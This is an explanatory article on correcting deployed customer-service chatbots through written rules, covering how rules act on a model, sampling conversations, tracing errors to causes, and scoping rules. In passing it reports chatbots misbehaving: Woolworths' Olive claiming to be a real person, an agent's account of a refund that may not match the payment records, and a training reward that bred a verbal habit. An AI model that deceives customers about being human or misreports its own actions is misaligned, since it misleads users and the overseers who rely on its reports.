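# Correcting deployed chatbots with plain-language instructions, and the limits of fixing errors without code

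## What it means to correct a chatbot in plain language

A chatbot is a program that converses with people in writing or speech. Many companies run one for customer service, usually built on a large language model, a system trained on an enormous body of text to continue whatever text it receives. These chatbots make mistakes, such as misquoting a policy or giving out a broken link. The operator is the company or person that deploys the chatbot, as distinct from the model's developer and the customers who talk to it. Operators often correct mistakes in ordinary language, without writing code or retraining the model. Someone on the support team types a sentence or two into a settings page, and from then on the model receives that text along with each customer's message.

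A plain-language correction is a written rule. Researchers were experimenting with short natural-language "patches" by 2022, and the big customer-service platforms have since made them a routine feature. Guidance, the version in the software company Intercom's chatbot Fin, dates to February 2025, according to the chatbot's update log (Fin, 2026).

A hypothetical furniture retailer accepts returns for 30 days and refunds defective goods for 12 months. Its chatbot has promised a customer a refund on an undamaged sofa after 45 days, which neither policy allows. A support manager finds the conversation and wants the next customer who asks the same question to get a different answer. Her options depend on how the chatbot is built.

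### The parts of a deployed chatbot

OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* lists a model, tools and instructions as the components of systems that act as well as talk. A customer-service chatbot normally has reference documents too.

The model writes the replies. Its developer's training produced a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model responds to any given text. The retailer cannot edit the weights and may not even be able to choose the model. Since March 2026, according to the update log, one of Intercom's own models has generated the final answer that every Fin customer sees.

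The instructions are part of the system prompt, the operator's standing text that the model reads before the customer's messages. A programmer building a chatbot from scratch would write this prompt as one document, but the platforms split it into boxes on a settings page. Intercom allows 100 live pieces of guidance of up to 2,500 characters each, and Zendesk, another large vendor, allows 40 instructions per chatbot. *Custom instructions*, from a third vendor, Ada, describes how the operator gives a rule a title, types it in and chooses which customers it covers.

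The reference documents are the help articles and policy pages from which the chatbot takes its facts. When a customer asks a question, the platform searches these documents and gives the model the passages it finds. Editing an article also takes no programming, and sometimes a rule can't replace it. In *Fin Guidance best practices*, Intercom's manual for rule-writers, Sher warns that Fin may keep naming competitors despite a rule against it, as long as their names remain in the articles it uses.

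Tools are functions that let the model affect other systems, for example by looking up an order or paying a refund. OpenAI's *Building agents* counts a system as an agent if it is connected to other systems and takes action, but not if it only answers questions. Connecting a tool can be technical work, though vendors supply ready-made connectors. The instructions for when to use the tool are written in plain language. A sample in Google Cloud's *Instructions* tells a weather agent, in English, to call its weather tool only for specific weather requests. If the furniture retailer's chatbot can only talk, staff now have to honour or withdraw its promise, but if it is an agent with a refund tool, it may already have paid the money.

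### How a written rule acts on the model

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Manning's *Core components*, a chapter of a programming textbook, accordingly treats language models as probabilistic machines that predict the next token. At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

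$$P_\theta(i \mid c) = \frac{e^{z_i(c;\theta)}}{\sum_j e^{z_j(c;\theta)}}$$

Here $c$ is all the text in the model's current input, including the rules, the passages from the help articles, the conversation and the reply so far. The score of token $i$ is $z_i$, and $\theta$ stands for the weights. Software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to $c$, and runs the calculation again for the next token.

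A written rule changes $c$ but not $\theta$. Suppose the manager adds "Do not promise a refund on an undamaged item after 30 days." In the next conversation about a 45-day-old sofa, that sentence is part of $c$, and it changes the scores so that words that begin a refusal become more likely and words that begin a promise become less likely. The share of replies that grant the refund might drop, to use made-up numbers, from 70 in 100 to 3 in 100. The promise is still possible because the formula gives no token a probability of exactly zero. Setting the software to always pick the highest-scoring token would remove chance, but it would not guarantee that the chatbot follows the rule, because the chatbot would always make the promise wherever the promise still had the highest score.

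How far the rule moves the probabilities depends on everything else in $c$, including the customer's phrasing, the other rules, and possibly a passage about the 12-month refund that the search returned. Nobody can tell the size of the effect from the rule's wording alone, so one has to test the rule and count the results.

A plain-language correction does not change the model's weights, so the model itself retains nothing of it. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods that steer models by verbal feedback, sorts these methods by when the feedback takes effect. Feedback that a model reads while in use affects only the task at hand, whereas feedback used in training changes the weights and therefore all later behaviour. A written rule is feedback of the first kind, and it lasts only because the platform stores it and gives it to the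 model again in later conversations.

Vendors' terms tend to obscure this by making correction sound like training. Intercom puts Guidance under a menu labelled "Train". Ada describes its coaching feature as a way for the chatbot to learn, but according to Ada's *Coaching tools*, the operator's feedback is saved as a "memory" that the chatbot will "consider" in similar conversations. This appears to be stored text that the platform retrieves when it seems relevant, and the description doesn't mention changing the model's weights.

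Correcting a chatbot by retraining it takes much more work, and the furniture retailer can't do it with one bad conversation and no access to the weights. Shi, Dinan and colleagues (2024), in *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade*, retrained BlenderBot 2, an earlier research chatbot. People who talked to its deployed successor had rated only 5 to 6 per cent of its messages, too few to train on directly. So the researchers trained one model to tell good replies from bad and another to rewrite the bad ones using the user's complaint. They then retrained the chatbot on the results, working from a data set of about 39,000 chatbot messages.

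### The difference from a line of code

A programmer could put the retailer's policy into the refund system itself:

`if days > 30 and not defective: refuse_refund()`

A line of code that handles refunds runs on every refund request, and if it is wrong, it is wrong in the same way for everybody until someone changes it. A code check is a program that inspects or blocks an output or an action, whatever the model has produced. A written rule does not guarantee the model's behavior in this way. Sher writes that Fin makes "a judgment call on whether to follow a guidance instruction". Zendesk's *Best practices for using instructions and custom tone of voice* tells operators to expect "strong guidance rather than rigid commands". Zendesk's example of a good instruction forbids financial advice and requires a disclaimer on anything a customer might mistake for it, but the company warns that the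 disclaimer will sometimes be missing. These warnings include no numbers, so an operator would have to measure the compliance rate, the share of relevant conversations in which the model follows the rule.

Some tasks that are trivial for a program cannot be done with a plain-language rule. Intercom states in a help article that Fin Guidance cannot count the links in a customer's message. Yet the same article includes a sample rule for catching spam that depends partly on whether a message contains three or more external links. The spam filter may work differently from the rest of Guidance, though the article does not explain. Still, the sample shows how easily someone can write a clear and sensible rule without knowing whether the system can carry it out.

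In exchange, a written rule can be applied to complaints in customers' own words. The line of code above needs a value for `defective`, which customers don't supply. They write that a leg has started to wobble, or that the fabric is not what they expected. A model can usually tell those two complaints apart, and the person writing the rule doesn't have to anticipate every way of wording them.

So vendors sell both rules and plain-language guidance. Intercom's escalation rules, which hand a conversation to a human, act on recorded data such as the customer's subscription plan, and the company calls them deterministic. Its escalation guidance covers situations that the operator describes in words. Operators can set up either one without programming, so a setting that needs no code doesn't necessarily leave the decision to the model. Another menu setting restricts a piece of guidance to an audience,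 such as customers on one plan, and Sher notes that it completely hides the guidance from Fin, Intercom's chatbot, in conversations with anyone else. Since April 2026, operators who want code have been able to put blocks of Python into Procedures, Fin's scripts for multi-step tasks.

### From a bad conversation to a live rule

The work begins with a person reading conversations, though at high volumes software first narrows down which ones to read. Intercom's Monitors score conversations against criteria that the operator sets, and give a reason for each score. In *Using Monitors to find and fix Fin answer issues*, Branca describes ten conversations that score badly for apparently different reasons, although seven of them trace back to the same outdated article. A reviewer has to know the product to see that. Branca wants the reviewer to write down the specific article, procedure or rule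 at fault, so that whoever fixes it doesn't have to find the problem again.

If a rule is the right repair, the next steps are similar across platforms. On Ada's platform, the reviewer opens the conversation and clicks the message that went wrong. The software drafts an editable description of when the feedback should apply. She then types up to 500 characters on what the chatbot should have said, or chooses another behaviour, such as transferring the customer to a person. She saves the correction and tries it in a test conversation.

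The order of those last two steps varies by platform. On Ada, the reviewer saves first and tests afterwards. On Zendesk, a new instruction starts inactive, so she can test it before it affects any customer. But once an instruction is active, saved edits reach customers immediately and deletion is permanent. Fin has a preview panel for testing a rule before enabling it, and since April 2026 it has kept earlier live versions that the operator can restore.

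Until recently, a change to a chatbot's instructions might get little testing before release. In Intercom's *Announcing Evals and Releases* (2026), a support-team lead at AutoDS recalls that her team could not test a change of guidance automatically, so they would "ship it and watch production". She is a customer praising a new product in the vendor's own announcement, but her admission is easier to believe because it is unflattering. The product runs simulated conversations against a proposed change and marks each as a pass or a fail. The operator can then release the change to some of the traffic first and roll it back if something looks wrong. If a live conversation later falls short, it can become a new simulation.

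Vendors differ in what they promise from a correction, and Wonderchat, a smaller one, promises the most. According to Wonderchat's *Correction Flags*, the operator fixes a wrong answer once "so the mistake doesn't return". This is marketing copy, and no measurements accompany it. A weaker claim could still be true. Wonderchat also offers to lock the wording of an answer, and if the software recognises a question and returns the stored reply, that reply will be the same each time. A locked answer would not help a customer whose question the software failed to recognise.

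Intercom is more guarded in its 2026 announcement. It calls its chatbot, Fin, "probabilistic", like any such system, and says that Fin can answer the same question in different ways. It also warns that changing one thing can affect another without anyone noticing. A regression is behaviour that was right before a change and wrong after it. Intercom estimates that a 1 per cent regression could affect thousands of conversations a day for its largest customers.

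The manager at the furniture retailer has written her rule and tried it once, and the chatbot refused the refund. That is little evidence that it will refuse every customer who wants to send back an undamaged sofa after 30 days, however they phrase the request. She also needs to know whether the rule works without changing how the chatbot handles other requests, so that a customer whose sofa frame cracks in the eighth month still gets a refund, and whether it will keep working after the shop has added twenty more rules and the vendor has replaced the model.

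## Finding the error and deciding whether an instruction can fix it

The manager at the furniture retailer wrote her rule after finding one bad conversation. She did not know how many other customers had received the same promise, or why the chatbot had made it. She would have to read more conversations to learn how common the error was, and examine the input the model had received when it made the promise to learn the cause.

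### How many conversations to read

Suppose the chatbot makes a certain error in a share $p$ of its conversations, and a reviewer reads $n$ conversations picked at random. The probability that she comes across the error at least once is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If an error occurs in 0.5 per cent of conversations, she will probably miss it in 100 readings, because the chance of seeing it at least once is only 39 per cent. She needs about 600 readings to raise that chance to 95 per cent. (In general, a 95 per cent chance takes about $3/p$ readings, where $p$ is the proportion of conversations with the error.) Even at this low rate, the error affects 50 customers a month if the retailer has 10,000 conversations in that time.

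A reviewer who finds no errors in 100 random conversations can be 95 per cent confident only that the error rate is below about 3 per cent, so the error could still affect up to about 300 of the retailer's customers a month. The formula also assumes that she recognises every instance of the error, but a reviewer who has forgotten the refund policy will see nothing wrong with a polite promise of a refund. If she misses one instance in five, she needs to read almost 750 conversations instead of 600.

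She can read fewer conversations if she knows where to look. If 5 per cent of conversations concern refunds and the error occurs only there, it affects one refund conversation in ten, and reading 29 random refund conversations gives her the same 95 per cent chance of seeing it. This works only for an error she already suspects, so she should still read some conversations from the full set.

Software can read far more conversations than an operator can. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes how the delivery company Meituan inspects its customer-service agents around the clock. An outside language model judges the conversations, and a failure counts only after an independent review. In the company's tests, inspection found faults in 4.60 per cent of cases handled by GPT-5.4, the commercial model that Meituan wanted to replace. At that rate, a human reader would have a 95 per cent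 chance of finding at least one fault within 64 conversations. But the rate covers all faults together. Any single kind of fault, such as a wrong refund promise, will be rarer, and an operator usually has to repair them one at a time.

### What complaints add and leave out

Customers complain about things that hardly any reviewer would think to put on a checklist or search the transcripts for. RNZ's *Australian supermarket giant reins in AI assistant claiming to be human* (2026) reports that in early 2026, users of Olive, the assistant of the supermarket chain Woolworths, wrote online that it had been rambling about its mother.

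Complaints come only from people who have noticed an error and mind it. A customer will complain if the chatbot wrongly refuses a refund, but if it wrongly promises one, the customer has no reason to complain until the company declines to pay. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim a bereavement refund later. The airline refused to honour the advice, and the passenger sued and won, as Uri Gal, a professor of business information systems, recounts in the University of Sydney's *Woolworths' AI agent rambled about its 'mother'* (2026). Gal also notes that Olive, the Woolworths agent, had been misquoting the prices of basic items, which came out in further testing after the stories about its mother. A wrong price probably matters more to a shopper than a strange anecdote, but it is much less entertaining to post about.

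Satisfaction scores are also a crude measure. The latest version of Meituan's in-house model had faults in 1.97 per cent of test cases, less than half the rate of GPT-5.4. Yet in the live comparison, user satisfaction was only 1.7 percentage points higher than with GPT-5.4. Customers may overlook many of the faults that an inspector catches, but test cases differ from live conversations, so this evidence is only suggestive.

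Flags raised by software have a different bias, because a filter catches only what someone set it to detect. If 30 of 100 flagged conversations contain the refund error, 30 per cent is the error rate among flagged conversations, not all conversations. The manager can conclude only that the error reached at least 30 of the month's 10,000 customers. Complaints and flags help her discover errors, but she needs a random sample to estimate how common they are.

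### Tracing an error to its cause

The transcript a customer sees leaves out most of what the model read. To diagnose an error, the manager needs the full record, which developers call a trace. It includes the system prompt, the passages the search returned, and every tool call with its result. She reads from the top and stops at the first thing that went wrong, since later mistakes often follow from it.

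Jiang and colleagues do much the same. They decide whether the model or another component caused a failure, and they report faults in other components to the people who own them. If the model was at fault, they cut the conversation off at the model's first wrong decision and work out what it should have done there. They also judge each conversation by the policy in force when it took place, so that an answer that was correct under last month's policy isn't counted as an error.

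The main thing to check is whether the model had the right information when it failed. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), a taxonomy of agent failures, distinguishes insufficient context, where the input lacks essential information, from wrong context and from a failure to follow instructions. All three can produce the same bad reply. A written rule adds text to the input, so it is most likely to work when the problem was missing text.

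If the trace doesn't reveal the cause, the manager can change one thing, such as removing a suspicious passage, and ask the question again. She should ask it many times, because an error that appears in 30 per cent of replies will be absent from five replies in a row 17 per cent of the time by chance. It also helps to vary the wording. *SelfHeal* (Islam, Raza and Wardat, 2026) describes an agent that seemed to have a faulty memory because it couldn't answer "What's my name?" from the earlier conversation. When the user asked "Do you know my name?", it answered correctly. A developer who relied on the first question would have tried to repair the memory, which was working.

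Even trained people can disagree about what caused an error. In *When Agents Fail* (Islam, Ayon and colleagues, 2026), two doctoral students independently labelled bugs by type, root cause, effect and component. They agreed only slightly at first, and reached near-perfect agreement after repeatedly comparing labels and discussing the differences. A support team will probably need to agree on definitions too. The table lists seven causes. A rule "cures" an error if it removes the cause, and "masks" it if it makes the error rarer but leaves the cause in place.

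| Cause | Evidence that identifies it | What a written rule can do |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or missing document | The trace contains a wrong or misleading passage, or nothing on the subject | Masks a wrong document; cures a missing fact by stating it, until the fact changes |
| Ambiguous policy | Staff disagree about the right answer; the chatbot's answer varies | Cures it, once somebody has decided what the policy is |
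| Faulty tool | The reply matches the tool's result, and the result is wrong | Masks it, for example by sending customers to staff |
| Old scripted answer | Nearly the same words follow the same trigger each time | Nothing, if the script bypasses the model |
| Habit from training | The behaviour persists across topics and without the operator's instructions | Masks it |
| Missing skill | The model keeps failing with all the facts and a clear instruction | Nothing for the skill itself; can send the task elsewhere |
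| Instruction lost from the context window | The chatbot obeys early in a conversation and not later; the later trace lacks the instruction | Nothing, if the new rule disappears too |

An error can have two of these causes at once, and then removing one of them will only make it rarer.

### Facts that are wrong or missing

Suppose the trace of the sofa conversation shows that the search returned a sentence about refunds within 12 months without its heading in the article, "Defective goods". The manager's rule against late refunds will make the error less common, but the model will still receive a misleading sentence. Rewriting the sentence to mention defects would be a better fix, and it may also prevent other errors that come from this article, as in Branca's example.

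Sometimes the operator can't edit the source of an error. In July 2025 xAI reported that its chatbot Grok 4 searched the internet when asked for its surname and found a viral meme in which it had called itself "MechaHitler". xAI could not remove the meme from the web, so it changed the prompt. Under the new rule, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces, the model should not trust outside sources about its own identity and should avoid searching in such cases. xAI later added the words "even when asked", presumably because the first version had left a gap. The rule masks the problem, since any search the model still runs can find the meme.

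An instruction is more likely to fix an error when the model simply lacks a fact. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, suspended access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, because of US export controls. It restored access on 1 July. Another of its models, Claude Opus 5, has reliable knowledge only up to the end of May, so it could not have learned about the suspension in training. Anthropic therefore added a notice to the model's system prompt giving the events and their dates. Anthropic's *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (2026), the French edition of a page that gives the prompt in English, dates the prompt to 24 July. Willison, who quoted the notice on 9 August, says it was meant to prevent incorrect answers about the export controls.

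Elsewhere in the prompt, Anthropic tells the model neither to confirm nor to deny claims about events after May 2026 that it cannot verify. The model might have applied that instruction to the suspension. So besides stating the fact in the notice, Anthropic explains that the events happened after the training data ends and tells the model to confirm them if a user asks. Because the notice could go out of date, Anthropic also tells the model to look for newer information whenever it can search.

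This comes about as close to fixing the error as a written instruction can, but the model learns only what the author included. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had ordered the company to restrict access for foreign nationals, and the company shut out everyone because it could not reliably verify nationality in real time. The notice omits that explanation, although it links to a company statement. Anthropic's *System prompts* also states that updates to these prompts apply to its own apps and not to the API, the interface through which other companies build on Claude, so a company that runs its own chatbot on Opus 5 would have to write a notice itself.

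Such a rule can become unnecessary when the model changes. Anthropic dropped a clarification about the Trump presidency once a newer model's training data covered it, according to *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, daily.dev's summary of a post by Willison.

### Policies, tools and scripts

Sometimes a chatbot gives wrong answers because nobody has decided what the right answer is. The retailer's 30 days could run from the order date or the delivery date. If the policy page doesn't specify, the model may use the order date with one customer and the delivery date with the next. The manager can test for this by asking two colleagues the same question. If they disagree, someone with authority has to decide, and the manager can then give the model that decision as a written rule. She should also add it to the policy page, where customers and staff will see it.

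The operator's own instructions can also be ambiguous. *AgentFixer* (Mulian, Galanti and colleagues, 2026) presents fifteen tools built at IBM for detecting failures in agents. Four of them check the system prompt alone, before any conversation, for contradictions, examples that don't match the instructions, missing edge cases and gaps in what the examples cover.

A faulty tool is easy to mistake for a faulty model. If the order system sends the order date in a field labelled "delivery date", the chatbot will work out the wrong deadline and give it to the customer. The manager can limit the damage by writing a rule that hands disputed dates to a person while someone repairs the field. The model can also cause failures in other software, for instance by leaving out data that the next program requires. Mulian and colleagues attribute nearly 38 per cent of task failures in the production systems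 they studied to output that other software could not read. Instructions about format can make these failures less common, but a code check is more reliable.

An agent's report of its own actions also needs checking. In Meituan's simulations, Jiang and colleagues use the order's recorded state to determine whether a refund or cancellation happened, rather than relying on the agent's account. A manager who reads "I've refunded your card" should likewise check the payment system before deciding what went wrong.

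Olive, the Woolworths assistant, made an error that came from an old script. Many older chatbots followed decision trees, in which a program matches a customer's message to a pattern and sends a prewritten reply. Mediaweek's *Woolworths reins in AI helper 'Olive' after unhinged 'mother' chats* quotes the company as saying that Olive has been around since 2018. In January 2026 Woolworths announced that it had teamed up with Google to expand what Olive could do. Complaints followed, and one user wrote on Reddit that Olive had asked for a date of birth and, on getting it, talked about its mother being born in the same year.

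This apparently came from a script, though it looked like a language model making things up. Woolworths explained that a team member had written a number of responses about birthdays several years earlier, as "a more personal way for Olive to connect with customers". The company had recently removed them because of the feedback. Gal infers from the company's comments that anything resembling a birthdate probably triggered a matching "fun fact" from an old decision tree. This fits the Reddit report, in which the mention of the mother came right after the date.

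If Gal is right, instructing the language model never to mention relatives would not have stopped the line, because the program would have sent it without using the model. Deleting the script fixes the error completely. But the company's explanation covers only the birthday responses. RNZ also quotes users who said that Olive claimed to be a real person, remembered its mother's angry voice and made fake typing sounds. Some of that may have come from other scripts, or from the model.

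The wrong prices had a different cause. Gal explains in the University of Sydney article that a language model has no access to today's prices unless it is connected to a live database, and that a weak connection can produce outdated ones. No written instruction could list the current price of everything in a supermarket. Woolworths could have instructed Olive to stop quoting prices, but that would have hidden the error and made the assistant less useful.

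### The goblin habit

A habit from training is harder to trace because an operator can't inspect how it got into the model's weights. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is an unusually full account of one such habit in a model the company trained itself.

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times and asked for them to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent, but these increases did not look especially alarming at the time.

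Mentions of the creatures increased again with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI looked at where they were appearing. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the one called "Nerdy" produced 2.5 per cent of all responses but 66.7 per cent of all mentions of "goblin". The word was therefore about 78 times as frequent per response under Nerdy as everywhere else.

OpenAI considered the Nerdy system prompt, which called for "playful use of language", only part of the explanation. During reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a scoring system rewards some of the model's answers over others, one reward was meant to encourage the Nerdy style. In 76.2 per cent of the data sets OpenAI audited, this reward tended to favour answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins over other answers to the same problems. Mentions had also risen by nearly the same proportion in training samples without the Nerdy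 prompt. OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread beyond the condition in which it was rewarded. Reusing the model's own answers as training data probably helped it spread.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. Employees testing that model in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, immediately noticed the goblins, and the company added a written rule. The rule, which Willison reproduces, prohibits talk of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query".

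OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the rule, for anyone who wants the creatures back. Removing the rule would bring them back only if the habit is still in the model's weights and the rule just suppresses it. OpenAI gives no figures for how well the rule worked.

An operator with a similar problem can't remove a reward from the vendor's training, but it can investigate the same way, by counting the unwanted phrase under each setting and then again with its own instructions switched off. If the phrase still appears, the operator's instructions are not the whole cause. This does not prove that training is the cause, because the vendor may have instructions that the operator can't see. Whether the cause is training or hidden instructions, a masking rule may be the best repair available until the vendor changes something.

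### Missing skills and missing instructions

A clearer instruction won't help a system that cannot do the task. For instance, Fin Guidance cannot count links, however the instruction is worded. Repeated failure on a simple version of the task, with all the necessary facts in the input, is evidence that the system lacks the skill. An operator can still write a rule that sends such requests to a person or a suitable tool.

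People may make this diagnosis too early. *Benchmarking and Studying the LLM-based Agent System in End-to-End Software Development* (2025) traced the failures of agents that build software from a list of requirements. The underlying model's lack of ability accounted for only 5.6 per cent of issues. Planning accounted for 55.8 per cent, including cases where the agent omitted or misread a requirement. Writing software is very different from answering questions about sofas, so the percentages may not carry over, but they are a reason to rule out other causes first.

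An instruction can also go missing. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and the software may drop or summarise earlier material in a long conversation. If the chatbot follows a rule for the first twenty messages and then breaks it, the manager should check whether the rule is still in the trace at the point of failure. If it is, the model failed to follow it, and better wording might help. If it isn't, a second rule added in the same place may also be lost. According to Anthropic's prompt for Opus 5, the company may attach a reminder to the user's message in its own apps to help the model keep its instructions over long conversations.

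### How often a change of prompt is the remedy

Few studies have counted how often changing the text fixes the error, and the best known to date come from programmers. For *SelfHeal*, Islam and colleagues collected 930 bugs in agents from Stack Overflow, GitHub and Hugging Face, where developers share code and ask for help, and sorted the repairs into 23 patterns. Only 5 to 7 per cent of the repairs changed a prompt. Developers more often added a missing step to the program, changed a parameter, or fixed a problem with an outside resource, such as a login or a model they had to download.

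The low overall figure for prompt changes doesn't show that a written rule is seldom the right repair for a wrong output. A support manager rarely deals with crashes. Her problem is usually a chatbot that runs normally but tells a customer something false. In the Stack Overflow data, crashes outnumbered wrong outputs by more than ten to one, so wrong outputs made up at most about 9 per cent of the bugs. Changing the prompt could even be the usual remedy for them if most of the prompt changes fixed wrong outputs, or a rare one if the changes mostly stopped crashes.

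*From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents* (2026) has a similar limitation. It covers about 57,780 development records from 30 open-source agents and classes 26,174 of them, or 45 per cent, as concerning the harness, the software around the model. That shows how much of the developers' work lies outside the model, but the percentage is not a failure rate, because a record can be a release note or a new feature. Even when the fault is in the prompt, the remedy isn't always a new sentence. *A Taxonomy of Prompt Defects in LLM Systems* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) pairs prompt defects with remedies that include automated guardrails and testing as well as better prompt design.

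Mulian and colleagues complain that one-off prompt tweaks fix a specific failure and do not generalise. They revised prompts too, but did so after their tools had found recurring faults across many runs of an IBM agent. They report that, with the revised prompts, mid-sized open models were competitive with GPT-based systems on WebArena, a test in which agents carry out tasks on websites. IBM was evaluating its own product, but the result suggests that rewording a prompt is more useful when it addresses a pattern of failures rather than the latest complaint.

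None of these counts describes a support chatbot that someone corrects through a settings page. The manager can make her own count by recording the cause of each error she confirms. If 20 of the first 30 errors come from help articles, she should spend the next week editing articles and write rules only for the errors that remain.

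## Writing a rule that applies where it should and nowhere else

The manager at the furniture retailer has traced the refund error and decided that a written rule can fix it. The quickest rule is "Never offer a refund after 30 days." That would probably stop the chatbot from promising a refund for the undamaged sofa. But it would also forbid a refund to a customer whose sofa frame cracks in the eighth month, even though the retailer's policy on defective goods entitles that customer to one.

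A conversation is in scope for a rule if the author wants the rule to apply to it, and out of scope if the chatbot should behave there as it did before. The manager knows that the conversation about the cracked frame is out of scope, but she hasn't written that down.

### Condition and consequence

In *Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches*, Murty, Manning and colleagues (2022) wrote corrections, or patches, in the fixed form "If c, then q", where c is a condition and q is a consequence. The patches were for models that classify text, for example by sorting restaurant reviews into positive and negative. One patch, "If food is described as bomb, then food is good", should change the classification of "The tacos were the bomb" but not of "The authorities found a bomb in the restaurant".

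Their system handles the condition and the consequence separately and then combines the results:

$$\text{Fix} = g(x,c)\cdot I(x,q) + [1-g(x,c)]\cdot f(x)$$

Here $x$ is the review and $c$ is the condition, whereas in the earlier formula for token probabilities $c$ was the model's whole input. The original model's answer, $f(x)$, gives a probability for each label. The gate, $g(x,c)$, is a number between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely the condition is to be true of the review. The interpreter, $I(x,q)$, gives a new answer based on the review and the consequence, $q$. The final answer is the new one when the gate is 1 and the original one when it is 0.

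Take the patch "If food is described as weird, then label is negative", and suppose the original model gives every review that contains "weird" a 60 per cent chance of being positive. For "The pizza at the restaurant was weird", the gate might be 0.95. The consequence dictates a negative label, so the interpreter gives "positive" no probability at all, and the combined figure is 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 0.6, or 3 per cent. For "The waiter was weird", the gate might be 0.02, and the figure hardly moves, from 60 to 59 per cent. (These numbers are invented, but the sentences come from the paper.)

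Murty and colleagues tested such patches on sentences that met the condition and on near misses that did not. Without a patch, the model gave the intended label to 50.0 per cent of the sentences that met the condition. Pasting the patch in front of the sentence, much as an operator adds a rule to a prompt, raised this to 68.7 per cent, but it also changed 36.2 per cent of the predictions on the near misses, which should have stayed the same. The system with a trained gate gave the intended label to every sentence that met the condition and changed no predictions on the near misses.

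The researchers had built those sentences from templates, and real reviews were harder. Among Yelp reviews that praised the food and criticised the service, or the reverse, the gated system gave the intended label 79.6 per cent of the time, against 55.7 per cent for the pasted patch and 52.1 per cent for the original model. The pasted patch did little damage here, leaving 97.6 per cent of the other predictions unchanged, but it improved on the original model by only 3.6 percentage points. The model was T5-large, which is far weaker at following instructions than current chatbots, so these percentages should not carry over to them.

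### Chatbots without a gate

A written rule in a chatbot works like the pasted patch. The model has no separate gate, so it has to determine whether the rule applies while writing the reply. The audience setting on some platforms is a kind of gate, but it uses recorded data, so it can't check for something unrecorded, such as whether a sofa leg has started to wobble.

Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *RLVF*, measured how far a chatbot applies such text beyond its scope. They used 100 pieces of feedback, half written by them and half by GPT-4, and each piece suited only some requests. One was to answer specific Python coding questions with code and no explanation. "Write a basic Queue class in Python" falls within its scope. "When did the Haitian revolution begin?" is clearly out of scope. "Is Python or Julia more popular for NLP?" is closer because it mentions Python, but it is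 still out of scope because it isn't a request for code.

The researchers put each piece of feedback into the prompt of Mistral-7B, a small open model, and told the model to use it only where it applied. They then compared each reply with the model's reply without the feedback, on a scale from −1 to 1. On requests where the feedback applied, the average was 0.677, so the replies followed it much better than before. On other requests, where the ideal was no change, the average size of the change in either direction was 0.503. Ordinary variation between replies presumably explains some of that, but it can't explain most of it, because the same measure was only 0.150 after the researchers retrained the model on examples of where to apply the feedback and where to ignore it.

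Current models still have this problem, at least with preferences that users have expressed. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, on 1,227 pairs of situations. Both situations in a pair have the same stored preference and the same request, but the preference should guide the answer in only one of them. In one pair, a user who drinks only hand-brewed single-origin coffee asks what to buy at a market stall. In the first situation the user has enough credit for one, and in the second the credit on the user's wristband covers only coffee from a self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5 chose correctly in both situations when it was given four prepared replies, but when it had to write its own, it told the user in the second situation to skip the urn and buy coffee later at another shop.

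In written answers, the eight models used the preference in both situations in 71 to 92 per cent of the pairs that Lu and colleagues scored. They handled both situations properly in only 3.6 to 18.3 per cent. A stricter prompt, which distinguished whether a preference is true from whether it applies, raised GPT-6 Astra's success from 17.9 to 26.8 per cent. The test deliberately leaves the model to infer the exception, so these figures are not failure rates for operators' rules. Some of the "wrong" answers are also debatable, since a person who really drinks only hand-poured coffee might prefer to wait. But the results are a good reason not to rely on a model to work out an exception that the rule's author could have stated.

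Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) had more success in *BenchPreS* with an instruction to be selective. They had models write formal messages, such as a loan application to a bank, for users whose stored preferences included jokes, emojis and nicknames. Gemini 3 Pro applied 86.5 per cent of the preferences that didn't belong in the message. With an added instruction to apply suitable preferences and suppress the others, this fell to 12.8 per cent, while its use of suitable preferences fell only from 88.7 to 84.9 per cent. GPT-5.2 improved less, with its use of unsuitable preferences falling from 41.0 to 21.5 per cent.

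The instruction may have helped so much because the exceptions were obvious. Models learn from their training data that loan applications rarely contain jokes, whereas the coffee problem requires some reasoning about the credit on a wristband. The retailer's exception is harder still in one respect, because it depends on a refund policy that a model can't learn from training and that someone has to put in the input.

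### Recognising an exception and then ignoring it

A model may apply a rule wrongly even if it can tell that the rule doesn't apply. In *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*, Jang, Jun and Lee (2026) asked several open models to label each stored preference "apply" or "suppress". On the cases from *BenchPreS*, Gemma-4-31B correctly labelled 99 per cent of the preferences it should suppress. But when the researchers asked it to write the message instead, it used those preferences heavily, and a judge model scored the leakage at 9.44 out of 10.

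The researchers then examined the scores behind the labels. Merely mentioning in the prompt that an answer would have to follow made the models more likely to choose "apply", even before they had written any of it. The models could still tell the two kinds of case apart about as well as before. Jang and colleagues reduced the leakage by subtracting a fixed amount from the score for "apply", but an operator with a settings page can't access these scores.

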